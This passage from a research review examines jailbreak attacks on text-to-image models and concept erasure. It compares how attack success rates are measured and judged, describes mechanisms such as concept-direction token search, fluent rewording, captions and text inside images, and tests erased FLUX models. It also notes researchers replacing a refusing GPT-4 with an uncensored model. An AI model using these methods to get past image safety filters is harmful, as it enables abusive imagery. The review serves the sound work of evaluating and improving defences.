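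An experiment by the same team supports this reading. When they retrained the three methods with Gemini in place of the weaker judge, the share of images that Gemini counted as violations rose from 0 to 13.0 percent for Curiosity, from 2.9 to 8.3 percent for the FGPI-style method, and from 0.3 to 1.7 percent for RPG-RT. Part of the earlier failure therefore came from rewarding the attacker for the wrong images.

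The team also tried three attacks that don't train a prompt writer in this way: SneakyPrompt, Perception-guided Jailbreak (PGJ), and MACPrompt, which mixes languages within a prompt. On open models, SneakyPrompt succeeded 100 percent of the time, PGJ 96 percent and MACPrompt 92 percent, close to the published rates of 100, 100 and 96 percent. On DALL·E 3, all three had a human-verified success rate of 0 percent.

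The attacks' own judges also gave 0 percent here, so the drop came from the target, although people often cite such zeros as evidence against weak judges. A commercial service with several filters is much harder to attack than an open model, and its operator can change it at any time. A year earlier, Cao and colleagues had measured 4.67 percent (14 of 300 images) for SneakyPrompt on DALL·E 3. Nobody can now tell whether the service improved in the meantime or NudeNet was wrong about those 14 images. A zero also has a margin of error, since SneakyPrompt's usual test set has about 200 prompts, and no success in 200 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent.

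### The 74 percent for simple rewording

*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) reports a much higher success rate in its abstract, "up to 74.47%" across all tested models and attack categories. The attacks were five kinds of rewording that anyone can write by hand, such as presenting the request as art or as teaching material.

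The reported rate is the best result for one attack, with Q16 as the judge. A prompt counted as a success if Q16 flagged at least one of its four images. For single images, the same attack and judge gave 54.95 percent. The target was an old U-Net model, which the text calls Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the table calls 1.5. The comparison also leaves out the original I2P prompts, so readers can't tell how much the attack added. That baseline may be well above zero, since FLUX.1 Dev reached 24.74 percent on I2P without an attack.

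Q16 may not measure this attack's success reliably. The attack's prompts describe a sculpted object instead of a living body, and a classifier that responds to the general look of an image may flag a statue that most people would accept. In the calibration by Kharlapenko and colleagues, 58 percent of Q16's nudity flags were correct on Leonardo.ai, the most permissive service, and 27 percent were correct on DALL·E 3.

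Mustafa and colleagues also give rates of 49 to 74 percent for four commercial systems, from 150 attempts per attack, without making clear who or what decided that an attempt had succeeded. They acknowledge that they relied on existing safety checkers and "qualitative inspection". Four of the twenty rates are also impossible with 150 attempts; 63.00 percent, for example, would be 94.5 successes. In the table for Stable Diffusion, the printed averages for the paper's own attacks don't match the columns they summarise. One attack scored 57.58, 43.38 and 35.62 percent with three judges, which averages 45.5, but the printed average is 35.54. These errors make the exact percentages a poor basis for comparison with other results, but they don't show that simple rewording fails.

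### Weak points in the rescoring

The calibration has limits. Kharlapenko and colleagues drew their annotators from their own team, gave them minimal guidance, and were also presenting a rival attack method. Strict labels make earlier methods look worse, but human review also cut the team's own best rate on DALL·E 3 from 24.4 to 13.3 percent.

The annotators agreed only moderately. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

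κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Agreement between annotators is measured by κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For nudity, κ was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the service. It was lower for other harms on DALL·E 3: 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. When people disagree this much, part of a judge's apparent error is uncertainty about the right answer. Reported success rates also depend on how borderline images are counted. The team counted them as non-violations, but the researchers behind an earlier attack might have counted some as successes.

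The table probably overstates Gemini's recall, because the team sampled the main nudity set by Gemini's own score and took extra images from the highest band. Violations that Gemini missed would be in the lower bands, which the sample under-represents. Some counts are also tiny. NudeNet's recall of 5 percent on Nano Banana 2 means it caught one violation out of 22.

Gemini's verdicts also depend heavily on the threshold. On 582 labelled images of sexual content, a threshold of 0.7 gave 70 percent precision and 84 percent recall. At 0.8, precision rose to 95 percent and recall fell to 39 percent. On the DALL·E 3 images alone, recall fell from 77 to 9 percent. Six other vision-language models agreed with Gemini on 75 to 84 percent of these images, and some matched the human labels slightly better than Gemini did. GPT-4.1 was not usable for this work because it declined to score 242 of the 582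 images.

The team acknowledges that its reproductions were best effort. For RPG-RT, they had the public code but not the ten original DALL·E 3 prompts, so they drew 33 from the released material. For PGJ, they had to replace GPT-4, which now refuses to do the rewriting, with an uncensored open model. They rebuilt FGPI from its description because they found no usable code or training data, although Xu and colleagues give an address for both. They tested this version on the local testbed, not on DALL·E 3, so the 85.71 percent figure has not been tested directly. The evidence that weakens it is indirect. The rebuilt method performed poorly elsewhere, and when Kharlapenko and colleagues ran FGPI's set of detectors on 433 DALL·E 3 images of non-sexual harms, only 24 percent of the flags were correct.

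Even if Gemini detects only 70 percent of violations on DALL·E 3, the three it detected for RPG-RT might mean a true count of four or five, still far below 17 prompts. The evidence that weak judges inflated earlier rates is strong, but the size of the inflation is uncertain, and for FGPI on DALL·E 3 it is unknown.

### One attack, several rates

Part of the disagreement comes from what papers measure rather than from how they judge images. Jin and colleagues' benchmark separates three quantities that other papers often merge. The bypass rate is the share of prompts that get past both the prompt filter and the image filter. The ASR is the share that get past both filters and produce a harmful image, with GPT-4o as the judge. For the human-verified ASR, annotators checked whether the images were harmful. The team ran five attacks with 400 prompts on several models, using GPT-4o-mini as the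 prompt filter and a CLIP-based classifier as the image filter.

On FLUX.1 Dev, 203 PGJ prompts got through (a bypass rate of 50.75 percent), GPT-4o judged the output of 13 to be harmful (an ASR of 3.25 percent), and people confirmed 11 (a human-verified ASR of 2.75 percent). Nearly all the prompts that got through had lost their harmful content. SneakyPrompt's bypass rate was only 8.25 percent, but its human-verified ASR was 8.00 percent, so almost every prompt that got through produced a harmful image. PGJ's bypass rate is therefore about six times SneakyPrompt's, while its human-verified ASR is about a third as high.

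With the results of Kharlapenko and colleagues, PGJ now has at least five different rates.

| Target | What the researchers counted | Rate for PGJ |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Success by the attack's own definition, reproduced | 96% |
| FLUX.1 Dev with two filters | Prompts that passed both filters | 50.75% |
| FLUX.1 Dev with two filters | The same, with a harmful image according to GPT-4o | 3.25% |
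| FLUX.1 Dev with two filters | The same, confirmed by people | 2.75% |
| DALL·E 3 | Violations confirmed by people | 0% |

The human check changed the benchmark's success rates little, which suggests that GPT-4o raised few false alarms there. It is weaker evidence about missed violations, because the annotators may have looked only at images that GPT-4o had already flagged. That would explain why the human-verified rate never exceeds the automatic one for any model or attack.

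The choice of starting prompts can distort an attack's reported success rate. Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, and 36.3 percent of its prompts turned out to be safe or irrelevant. Another 35.1 percent concerned copyright, which the original labels did not cover, leaving fewer than three in ten prompts for other kinds of harmful content. A harmless prompt can still produce a harmful image, so I2P remains useful for measuring how often a model does so unprompted. But a rate on I2P is not an attack success rate in the usual sense, because most of the prompts are not requests for the kinds of harm the rate is supposed to measure.

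Chouldechova and colleagues offer a general test for when two rates are comparable. A measured ASR estimates an underlying probability that depends on the definition of success, the mix of harmful requests, and the attacker's resources. Comparing two rates makes sense if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate measures its own probability accurately. Comparisons between one image and the best of ten are common in this field, but they are like comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Statistical significance does not make such a comparison valid, because a larger sample makes each estimate more precise without changing what it measures.

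For any reported rate, a reader can ask:

- Is it a share of images, of prompts, or of prompts after several rounds of revision, and how many images did each prompt get?
- Does success require a harmful image, or only a prompt that passes the filters?
- Who or what was the judge, and how well did it agree with people on images from this system?
- Did the attack train against the same judge that scored it?
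- How often did the original, unaltered prompts succeed?
- How many different prompts lie behind the percentage?
- Which version of the model did the researchers attack, with which filters, and when?

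## Why diffusion transformers respond differently to reworded prompts

Researchers developed most published attacks using older versions of Stable Diffusion, which encode prompts with CLIP alone. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 also use T5 and process text and image tokens in one sequence. Some older attacks work less well on these models. One explanation is that CLIP's vectors mainly reflect individual words while T5's reflect whole sentences, so an odd word that changes CLIP's vectors has little effect on T5's. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first appears.

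### A direction for a concept

Ring-A-Bell, one of the token-level attacks on erased models, starts from pairs of prompts that differ in a single idea. "A man with a bicycle" and "a man with a suitcase" would be a harmless pair. Subtracting the encoder's vectors for the second prompt from those for the first cancels most of what the two share. The average over N pairs is the concept direction:

ĉ = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(prompt i with the concept) − f(prompt i without it)]

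Here f is the text encoder. The attack adds a multiple of the direction ĉ to the vectors of another prompt P, which gives f(P) + βĉ, and then searches for tokens that f encodes as similar vectors.

In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) computed the direction for nudity from the 50 pairs that Ring-A-Bell's developers released, once with CLIP and once with T5. They searched each encoder's vocabulary for the five words nearest to that direction. The nearest among CLIP's 49,408 entries were "nudes", "nude", "naked", "topless" and "shirtless", while the nearest among T5's 32,100 were "matter", "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline".

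This is a good explanation of why Ring-A-Bell transfers badly. The attack has to turn a direction back into words, and in T5 the nearest words are unrelated to the concept. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that T5 captures the meaning of sentences, but the experiment does not test this, because an encoder with random vectors would also return unrelated words. T5, unlike CLIP, was not trained to give matching inputs similar vectors, so it may well represent the concept in a form that a nearest-word search can't find. Park and colleagues saw the same trends in T5 as in CLIP when they separated unsafe terms from harmless ones, so T5 does seem to encode the distinction.

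A second experiment by Jiang and colleagues is also ambiguous. They shuffled the words of one prompt, "A red car driving on a beautiful mountain highway", and FLUX.1 Dev still drew a red car, the mountain and the highway. They take this as a sign that T5 attends to the overall meaning of the sentence. But a model that ignored grammar and drew everything mentioned would produce much the same picture. A prompt whose meaning depends on word order, such as "a dog chasing a cyclist", would have been a better test.

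### Reading a word's influence in FLUX

Of FLUX's two text encoders, CLIP supplies only one summary vector, which enters the network with the time t, while T5 supplies the table of token vectors that joins the image tokens. Jiang and colleagues report that optimising CLIP's vectors had a negligible effect on the picture. In Stable Diffusion 3, half the rows of the table come from CLIP, so tokens that exploit CLIP probably have more influence there than in FLUX.

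Inside the network, every token has a query vector and a key vector. Joint attention stacks those of the text and image tokens and compares all of them at once:

Q = [Q(text); Q(image)]

K = [K(text); K(image)]

W = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here d is the length of each query vector, and the softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. Row i of W holds the weights that token i places on each token in the sequence, and column j holds the weights that every token places on token j.

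In the blue teapot example, the column for "teapot" contains one weight for each image patch. These weights can be laid out as a heat map, which should be brightest where the teapot is taking shape. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, but Jiang and colleagues found such maps there too, including one for the word "soccer". They call this attention localisation, and argue that existing methods for erasing concepts from FLUX all end up suppressing the columns of the unwanted words.

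The attention map for one word may also reflect other words, because text tokens exchange information with each other and with the image. In later blocks, for example, the column for "teapot" may also contain information from "blue". A high weight shows where the network uses a token, but it doesn't show that the token caused what appears there.

Each column also corresponds to one token, so weakening it may not suppress the concept that a safety measure targets. A measure that weakens only the "bicycle" column would not affect a prompt that describes the wheels, frame and saddle instead.

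### Why searching for tokens is slow

Some token-level attacks, such as UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, use the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in each number of the text table would affect the result. In Jiang and colleagues' setup, T5's table has up to 256 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 1.05 million. CLIP's has 77 rows of 768, or about 59,000, so T5's is nearly 18 times larger. Optimising one prompt for FLUX took them more than 20 minutes, while generating an image took about half a minute.

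They attribute the delay to the size of the table and to the tens of thousands of vocabulary entries that the attack must consider at each step. Vocabulary size can't explain why FLUX is slower than older models, because T5 has a smaller vocabulary than CLIP. The size of the networks probably matters too, since each step runs through the text encoder and the denoising network, and both are much larger in FLUX than in early Stable Diffusion.

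Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap between kinds of attack in their timings on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a faster variant of the 3.5 model. MMA-Diffusion needed an average of 1,551 seconds, almost 26 minutes, for each successful jailbreak, while PGJ, which writes fluent look-alike prompts, took 54 seconds. Slowness protects a model only weakly, because one graphics card can still work through 72 prompts a day at 20 minutes each.

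### Odd tokens and fluent descriptions

These differences suggest that a model that represents whole sentences well should be less vulnerable to odd strings of tokens and more vulnerable to fluent descriptions of a forbidden thing. Under the imaginary ban on bicycles, it would not draw a bicycle from a string that only CLIP places near "bicycle", but it would draw one from a description of the wheels, frame and saddle. A longer token limit should make such descriptions more effective, since CLIP cuts them off after 77 tokens.

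Jiang and colleagues tested several attacks on FLUX.1 Dev with no concepts erased. They used 109 I2P prompts associated with nudity and 235 associated with other harmful content. NudeNet checked the images from the first set for nudity, and Q16 checked those from the second for violence. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Attack on unmodified FLUX.1 Dev | Type of prompt | Nudity | Violence |
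|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original I2P prompts | 44.04 | 65.53 |
| Ring-A-Bell | Token-level | 40.36 | 75.74 |
| Ring-A-Bell Union, an enhanced version | Token-level | 65.14 | 81.70 |
| Reason2Attack | Fluent | 67.88 | 71.91 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Token-level, using the weights | 100.00 | 87.23 |

The nudity results partly fit the hypothesis. Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 44 prompts, four fewer than the original wording, while fluent rewriting succeeded on 74. For violence, the order reversed, and Reason2Attack added less than any of the token-level attacks. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on every nudity prompt, so strange tokens can still control FLUX if the attacker has the weights and enough time to search for them. The team had to rebuild Reason2Attack from its description because no official code was available, and a better implementation might have done better. The comparison also doesn't include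 a U-Net, so it can't show whether the change of architecture made either kind of attack easier or harder.

Zheng and colleagues ran the same attacks on a U-Net (SDXL) and a transformer (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo), both with a text filter and an image filter. On the transformer, their own attack, JANUS, reached an overall attack success rate of 43.15 percent with eight images per prompt. The best earlier attack, QFA, reached 25.30 percent using a token-level method that needs no queries to the image model.

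| Attack | SDXL, after the text filter | 3.5 Turbo, after the text filter | SDXL, overall | 3.5 Turbo, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 61.10 | 15.15 | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| QFA | 62.00 | 28.65 | 24.26 | 25.30 |
| SneakyPrompt | 52.74 | 31.00 | 18.49 | 11.24 |
| PGJ | 46.88 | 41.21 | 19.95 | 17.15 |
| JANUS | 64.83 | 46.65 | 58.20 | 43.15 |

The "after the text filter" columns, which count only prompts that passed that filter, appear to strongly support the hypothesis but are inconsistent with the overall rates. In those columns, MMA-Diffusion's unreadable strings lost three quarters of their success on the transformer, while PGJ's fluent prompts lost about an eighth. The paper defines the overall rate as the share of prompts that pass the text filter multiplied by the success rate among those prompts. Each attack passed the filter equally often in both tests, so its two rates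 should fall in the same proportion. However, MMA-Diffusion's overall rate fell by less than a fifth, and QFA's rose slightly.

The same definition casts doubt on the 25.30 percent figure. QFA got 37 percent of its prompts past the text filter, and 37 percent of 28.65 percent is about 10.6 percent. If the rates after the text filter are right, the best earlier attack on the transformer was PGJ, at about 13.5 percent. JANUS's own figures agree with each other to within a percentage point, so it still appears to lead, though by an uncertain margin. Whether these results show that transformers resist odd tokens depends on which columns are correct.

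JANUS's results don't fit the hypothesis well. It picks tokens position by position from learned probabilities, and its reward doesn't require fluent text, yet it did best on the transformer, Stable Diffusion 3.5. However, that model has CLIP encoders as well as T5, so the tokens may have worked through CLIP. Jin and colleagues' human-checked results on FLUX.1 Dev also run against the hypothesis, since SneakyPrompt had more successes than PGJ.

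"Fluent" may be too broad a category. A rewrite that describes an object's parts, such as those of a bicycle, works better the more literally the model follows it. A rewrite that substitutes a look-alike can work worse, because a very faithful model asked for three white table-tennis balls in a nest may draw their seams, so they no longer pass for eggs. If so, models that follow prompts more closely would be more vulnerable to literal descriptions and less vulnerable to some substitutions. The experiments above do not separate the two kinds of rewrite.

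*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) similarly argues that when a prompt combines several harmless things into a harmful scene, a model that follows instructions more accurately is more likely to draw that scene. Safety measures that check each concept separately will miss it. The paper also warns against mistaking a model's inability for safety, since a model may avoid the harm only because it leaves out one of the objects, and its successor may draw them all.

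A cleaner test would run several wordings of the same request on models that differ only in their text encoder. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) includes a small prompt set of roughly this kind, with 30 template prompts rewritten by hand as longer, more complex sentences with the same core meaning. The paper generates images from both versions with seven models. The rewrites also contain more descriptive detail, which could change the result regardless of grammar. Five of the models are multimodal language models, so comparing them with the others would not isolate the effect of T5 or joint attention.

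### What undefended transformers draw

Before testing their own defence, Xue and colleagues measured how often four open diffusion transformers produced harmful images with no added safety measures. They tested FLUX.1 Dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, PixArt-XL and Qwen-Image, the predecessor of Qwen-Image-2.0. Each cell gives the prompt-level ASR, then the image-level ASR, in percent.

| Model | I2P, 4,703 prompts | MMA-Diffusion, 1,000 prompts | MM-SafetyBench, 1,680 prompts |
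|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 53.97, 24.74 | 46.34, 15.49 | 43.12, 13.36 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.79, 45.71 | 64.28, 23.15 | 66.47, 26.56 |
| PixArt-XL | 66.38, 42.57 | 51.17, 21.83 | 61.12, 34.30 |
| Qwen-Image | 75.73, 41.66 | 70.48, 25.51 | 86.07, 37.04 |

Little in the three datasets tests rewording, although the paper describes them all as jailbreak datasets. Most I2P prompts are not attacks. The MMA-Diffusion data contain both original requests and optimised attacks, and the team used the entries labelled "target_prompt", which, judging by the name, are the originals. MM-SafetyBench comes from research on chatbots that accept images, and its prompts cover 14 subjects, including fraud, malware and legal opinions. The table therefore shows what these models draw in response to plain or incidental requests, which provides a high baseline for measuring an attack.

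Some of the rates are questionable. FLUX.1 Dev produced flagged images for 46.34 percent of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, which request sexual content, and for 44.56 percent of the prompts in I2P's sexual category, many of which don't openly ask for anything sexual. A model that followed prompts closely should have shown a much larger gap. Earlier filtering of the training data may have made FLUX.1 Dev bad at explicit images, but the judges may also be unreliable. On Qwen-Image, they flagged at least one image for 88.10 percent of the prompts about legal opinions, and it is unclear what would make an image of a legal opinion prohibited.

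Xue and colleagues interpret flags on such unusual subjects as evidence that harmful images share visual cues across categories, but false alarms from Q16 seem a simpler explanation. On I2P, the team generated FLUX.1 Dev's images at 256 by 256 pixels and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's at 512 by 512, so part of FLUX's apparent advantage could come from its images being small and unclear.

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a far higher figure for FLUX.1 Dev, 90.8 percent. This is the share of 500 randomly chosen unsafe prompts for which a vision-language judge found the requested harmful concept in the 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image. The researchers needed harmful images as negative examples for training, and they chose FLUX.1 Dev because it followed prompts well. The prompts, judge and image size differ from those of Xue and colleagues, but the result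 suggests that FLUX.1 Dev usually generates harmful content when the prompt is clear, and that its 24.74 percent on I2P reflects the vagueness of many prompts more than any tendency to avoid such content.

Image quality also falls little when the subject is harmful. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested five open models, including community versions that bypass restrictions, with unsafe prompts derived from news captions. The models largely kept the image quality they had on harmless prompts. Rewording a request therefore helps an attacker mainly when a filter or an alignment method defends the model.

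### Harm from a picture and its caption together

Newer image models can write legible text inside a picture, so they can cause harm by combining a harmless image with harmless words. This kind of harm hardly existed when models produced only garbled letters. For example, a photograph of a flat bicycle tyre and the words "Ready to race" are each harmless, but together they make a joke at the owner's expense. An ordinary photograph of a person and an ordinary phrase can combine in the same way to insult an ethnic group.

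*Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 1,400 such prompts. Each describes a scene and gives the words for a sign in it. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and the team removed any whose scene or sign text was harmful on its own, then kept the strongest tenth of the rest. The benchmark has 500 prompts on hate speech, 400 on physical harm, 300 on fraud and 200 on pornography. The table shows the share of images that GPT-4o judged unsafe and a spelling score that gives credit for partly correct text.

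| Model | Unsafe images (%) | Partial spelling accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDalle | 69.1 | 48.4 |
| DALL·E 3 | 68.2 | 50.4 |
| Proteus | 62.9 | 31.4 |
| DeepFloyd | 59.1 | 37.0 |
| SDXL | 44.4 | 18.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 38.2 | 16.4 |
| GlyphControl | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| DALL·E 2 | 25.1 | 4.9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 7.4 | 3.3 |

The rates for the two DALL·E models cover only images that passed OpenAI's filters. For DALL·E 3, 76.9 percent of images passed, so about 52 percent of all its prompts produced an unsafe image.

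Across the nine models, the two columns have a correlation of about 0.94. This is partly due to the scoring, because the team instructed GPT-4o to label any image without clear text as safe. The pattern also appears within DALL·E 3, whose hate-speech images counted as unsafe in 73.9 percent of cases when the text was fully correct and in 43.2 percent when it was entirely wrong, as misspelt words can still be readable enough to offend.

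GPT-4o agreed with human labels on only 74.3 percent of 482 test images, and it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the safe ones. If it made that mistake equally often with every model, none could score much below 24 percent. Safe Latent Diffusion scored 7.4 percent, so the rate of false flags must vary across models, probably with the amount of readable text. The broad ranking is believable, but gaps of a few points between models mean little.

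The benchmark also helps separate the effect of the text encoder from that of the diffusion transformer. DeepFloyd combines T5 with an older U-Net design and scored well above Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL, which fits the idea that T5 increases this risk. But OpenDalle and Proteus scored higher still, and they descend from SDXL, which uses only CLIP, so neither T5 nor a diffusion transformer is necessary for the problem.

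Filters that examine text and images separately did badly. In a set of 7,000 prompts, one fifth of them unsafe, a filter that passed everything would be 80 percent accurate. OpenAI's moderation system was 80.3 percent accurate on hate speech and did worse than passing everything on pornography. Q16, applied to the finished images, was 65.0 percent accurate on the hate-speech images, compared with 59.9 percent for passing everything.

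Liu and colleagues later added two diffusion transformers. Stable Diffusion 3 produced unsafe images for 57.0 percent of the prompts and FLUX.1 Dev for 47.4 percent. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in the meantime, so these two rates can be compared with each other but not with the nine rates above. FLUX.1 Dev scored higher on spelling (63.5 against 59.0 percent) but produced unsafe images less often, so spelling is not the only factor, even though it explains much of the difference among older models.

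Models have become much better at rendering legible text since then. On the text-rendering part of *UniGenBench++* (2025), a benchmark of how well models follow prompts, FLUX.1 Dev scores 32.18, FLUX.2 Max scores 89.38, and the smaller, open FLUX.2 Klein 9B scores 42.82. Without better safeguards, the strongest of these models should be considerably more vulnerable to caption attacks than the models Liu and colleagues tested.

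*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) reports an attack that places harmful English text inside harmless-looking images. The attack clearly outperformed earlier jailbreaks at this task on seven models, and the paper attributes its success to moderation that checks what a picture shows but not the text in it. *TYPO* (2026) studies detailed harmful instructions in posters and manuals, testing GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro, Qwen-Image-2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. Commercial systems may refuse a direct request for such text but still produce it in an image.

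## Removing a concept from the model's weights

Concept erasure appeals most to developers of open models, because anyone who downloads a model can delete its filter, while an edit to the weights leaves no separate part to delete. However, most erasure methods train the model on the concept's name or a few phrases that contain it. A prompt that describes the same picture in other words may therefore still produce it, as often happens with FLUX.1 Dev.

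### Training a model away from a concept

Much later work builds on ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. ESD needs no pictures of the concept, only its name. It aims to make an image x less probable the more clearly it shows the concept c:

P(new)(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

Here P is the original model's probability and η sets the strength of the removal. If the concept is "bicycle", the formula divides the probability of a picture that clearly shows a bicycle by a number close to 1, and the probability of a picture without one by a much smaller number. Pictures with bicycles therefore become less likely relative to pictures without them.

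A diffusion model can't compute these probabilities directly, but its noise predictions indicate how a noisy latent would have to change to become more probable. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) = P(x | c)P(c) / P(x), so the direction of change for the new distribution is

∇log P(x) − η[∇log P(x | c) − ∇log P(x)]

Each gradient corresponds to a prediction that the original model can make, either with the prompt or without it. Putting the predictions in place of the gradients gives the training target:

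ε(target) = ε*(empty) − η[ε*(c) − ε*(empty)]

The star marks a frozen copy of the original model. The term in brackets is the same difference that guidance multiplies to make an image follow its prompt, but here the minus sign reverses its direction.

In each training step, the edited model partly denoises a latent with the prompt "bicycle". The frozen original model predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with "bicycle" and once with an empty prompt. The program combines these predictions into a target and adjusts the edited model so that its own prediction for "bicycle" moves closer to it. After 1,000 steps, the prompt "bicycle" steers the edited model away from generating bicycles. The target uses only these two prompts, so the response to "two thin wheels in line, joined by a metal frame" changes only to the extent that it depends on the weights that training changed.

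Developers can choose which weights to retrain. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where text enters the U-Net, and suits concepts that appear only when the prompt names them, such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes the rest of the U-Net, which helps form objects such as bicycles whether or not the prompt names them. Gandikota and colleagues recommended ESD-u for nudity because many prompts that lead to nude images never mention it.

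ESD-u cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134 when tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the 4,703 I2P prompts. In a separate test on ten kinds of object, an image classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6 percent of images, down from 78.2 percent. Churches were much harder to erase, with recognition falling only from 73.8 to 54.2 percent. Some edited models stopped drawing the crosses but still drew the building. Erasure can remove a concept's most distinctive part and leave others that users can still request by describing them.

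Gandikota and colleagues wrote that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Later work, some of it by members of the same team, contradicts this.

*Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) describes UCE as changing the cross-attention weights so that an unwanted concept, such as "nudity", produces the output of a harmless one, such as "person". ConceptPrune removes neurons tied to the unwanted concept and needs no retraining. MACE fine-tunes the cross-attention layers and can erase up to 100 concepts at once, according to *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025).

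### Erasure without cross-attention

FLUX has no cross-attention layers for these methods to edit. Its text and image tokens alter each other from block to block, so information about the bicycle is soon in the image tokens too, where an edit to the text weights probably has less effect.

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *EraseAnything*, which presents the first erasure method designed for such models. When they applied ESD, UCE and other methods to FLUX, parts of the concept survived, an effect they call concept residue. They then blanked the attention column of the unwanted word. This removed the ball from the image for "A child is kicking soccer", but changing the word to "soccerrs" brought it back.

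EraseAnything instead trains a LoRA, a small addition to the model's weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

The original matrix W stays fixed, and training adjusts only B and A, two thin matrices whose product is added to W. The addition takes up 3.57 MB per concept. A developer would have to merge it into W before release, because users can leave out a separate add-on. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024), which introduces the EAP method, points out this weakness in another add-on method.

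Training alternates between two objectives. The first removes the concept:

L(erase) = L(ESD) + L(attention)

L(ESD) applies ESD's target to FLUX, with velocities in place of noise predictions:

v(target) = v*(empty) − η[v*(c) − v*(empty)]

L(attention) is the sum of the attention weights on the concept's tokens, so lowering it weakens their influence. At first the model learned the unwanted word's position in the sentence, so the team shuffled the words of each training sentence.

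The second objective protects everything else:

L(keep) = L(LoRA) + L(contrast)

L(LoRA) trains the model on six to ten images generated by the original model, so that erasing "bicycle" from "a boy on a bicycle" should still leave the boy. These images also contain the erased concept, so this loss term seems to work partly against the erasure. L(contrast) compares attention maps. It should make the erased word's map differ from a synonym's and resemble those of unrelated words generated by GPT-4o.

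Two of the printed formulas don't match this description. The formula for L(ESD) subtracts a single number from a vector, and minimising the formula for L(contrast) would pull the erased word towards its synonym. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) reprints both with the same problems. Gao and colleagues presumably trained with formulas closer to the description.

They also tested a mild form of rewording, in which a synonym replaces the object's name. After they erased objects such as soccer balls, a CLIP classifier recognised the object in 12.5 percent of cases when the prompt used the original name and 18.6 percent when it used the synonym. The gap is small, but the training itself uses a synonym. Prompts that describe the object's parts without naming it would be a harder test.

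### Attacks on erased versions of FLUX.1 Dev

Jiang and colleagues ran a broader test, first published in October 2025 and revised in 2026. They attacked seven concept-erased versions of FLUX.1 Dev with the prompts they had used on the unmodified model. They also kept the same judges, with NudeNet's detection threshold set at 0.6. Two of the versions use ESD, at strengths 1 and 3. AC stands for Ablating Concepts, an older method. The first table gives the attack success rate for nudity, in percent.

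| Version of FLUX.1 Dev | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | Ring-A-Bell Union | Reason2Attack | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 44.04 | 40.36 | 65.14 | 67.88 | 100.00 |
| AC | 32.11 | 27.50 | 44.03 | 73.39 | 85.32 |
| ESD, strength 1 | 21.10 | 11.01 | 24.77 | 59.63 | 76.14 |
| ESD, strength 3 | 14.67 | 18.34 | 29.36 | 56.88 | 70.64 |
| EraseAnything | 29.35 | 29.35 | 42.20 | 71.55 | 82.57 |
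| EAP | 44.04 | 35.77 | 45.87 | 69.72 | 98.16 |
| ConceptPrune | 10.09 | 11.92 | 20.18 | 40.36 | 64.22 |
| MACE | 30.27 | 32.11 | 40.36 | 60.55 | 79.81 |

Erasure reduced nudity in every version except EAP, but Reason2Attack's fluent rewrites brought much of it back. EraseAnything failed on 32 of the 109 original prompts and on 78 after rewriting. ConceptPrune held up best, but its failures still rose from 11 to 44.

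These increases overstate how far rewording defeats erasure, because rewriting also raised the unmodified model's rate, from 44.04 to 67.88 percent. A rewriter that aims for nudity can turn a vague I2P prompt into a clearer request. To allow for this, each erased model can be compared with the unmodified one under the same attack:

protection = 1 − ASR(erased) / ASR(unmodified)

Protection is 100 percent if erasure prevented every success and 0 if it made no difference. The table gives protection calculated from the published rates, rounded to whole percentages.

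| Erased version and harm | No attack | Ring-A-Bell Union | Reason2Attack | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseAnything, nudity | 33 | 35 | −5 | 17 |
| ConceptPrune, nudity | 77 | 69 | 41 | 36 |
| EraseAnything, violence | 19 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| ConceptPrune, violence | 26 | 35 | 42 | 36 |

For nudity, EraseAnything still protected against Ring-A-Bell Union's odd tokens but gave no protection against fluent rewriting. The negative value reflects only 78 successful prompts instead of 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clearer requests alone can't explain the loss of protection, because the unmodified model also received rewritten prompts.

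Rewriting nearly halved ConceptPrune's relative protection against nudity, from 77 to 41 percent, but the gap between its failure rate and the unmodified model's shrank only from 34 to 28 percentage points. Most of the rise in its failures could therefore come from the rewritten prompts being more explicit.

The violence results don't show the same effect. The rates in percent were:

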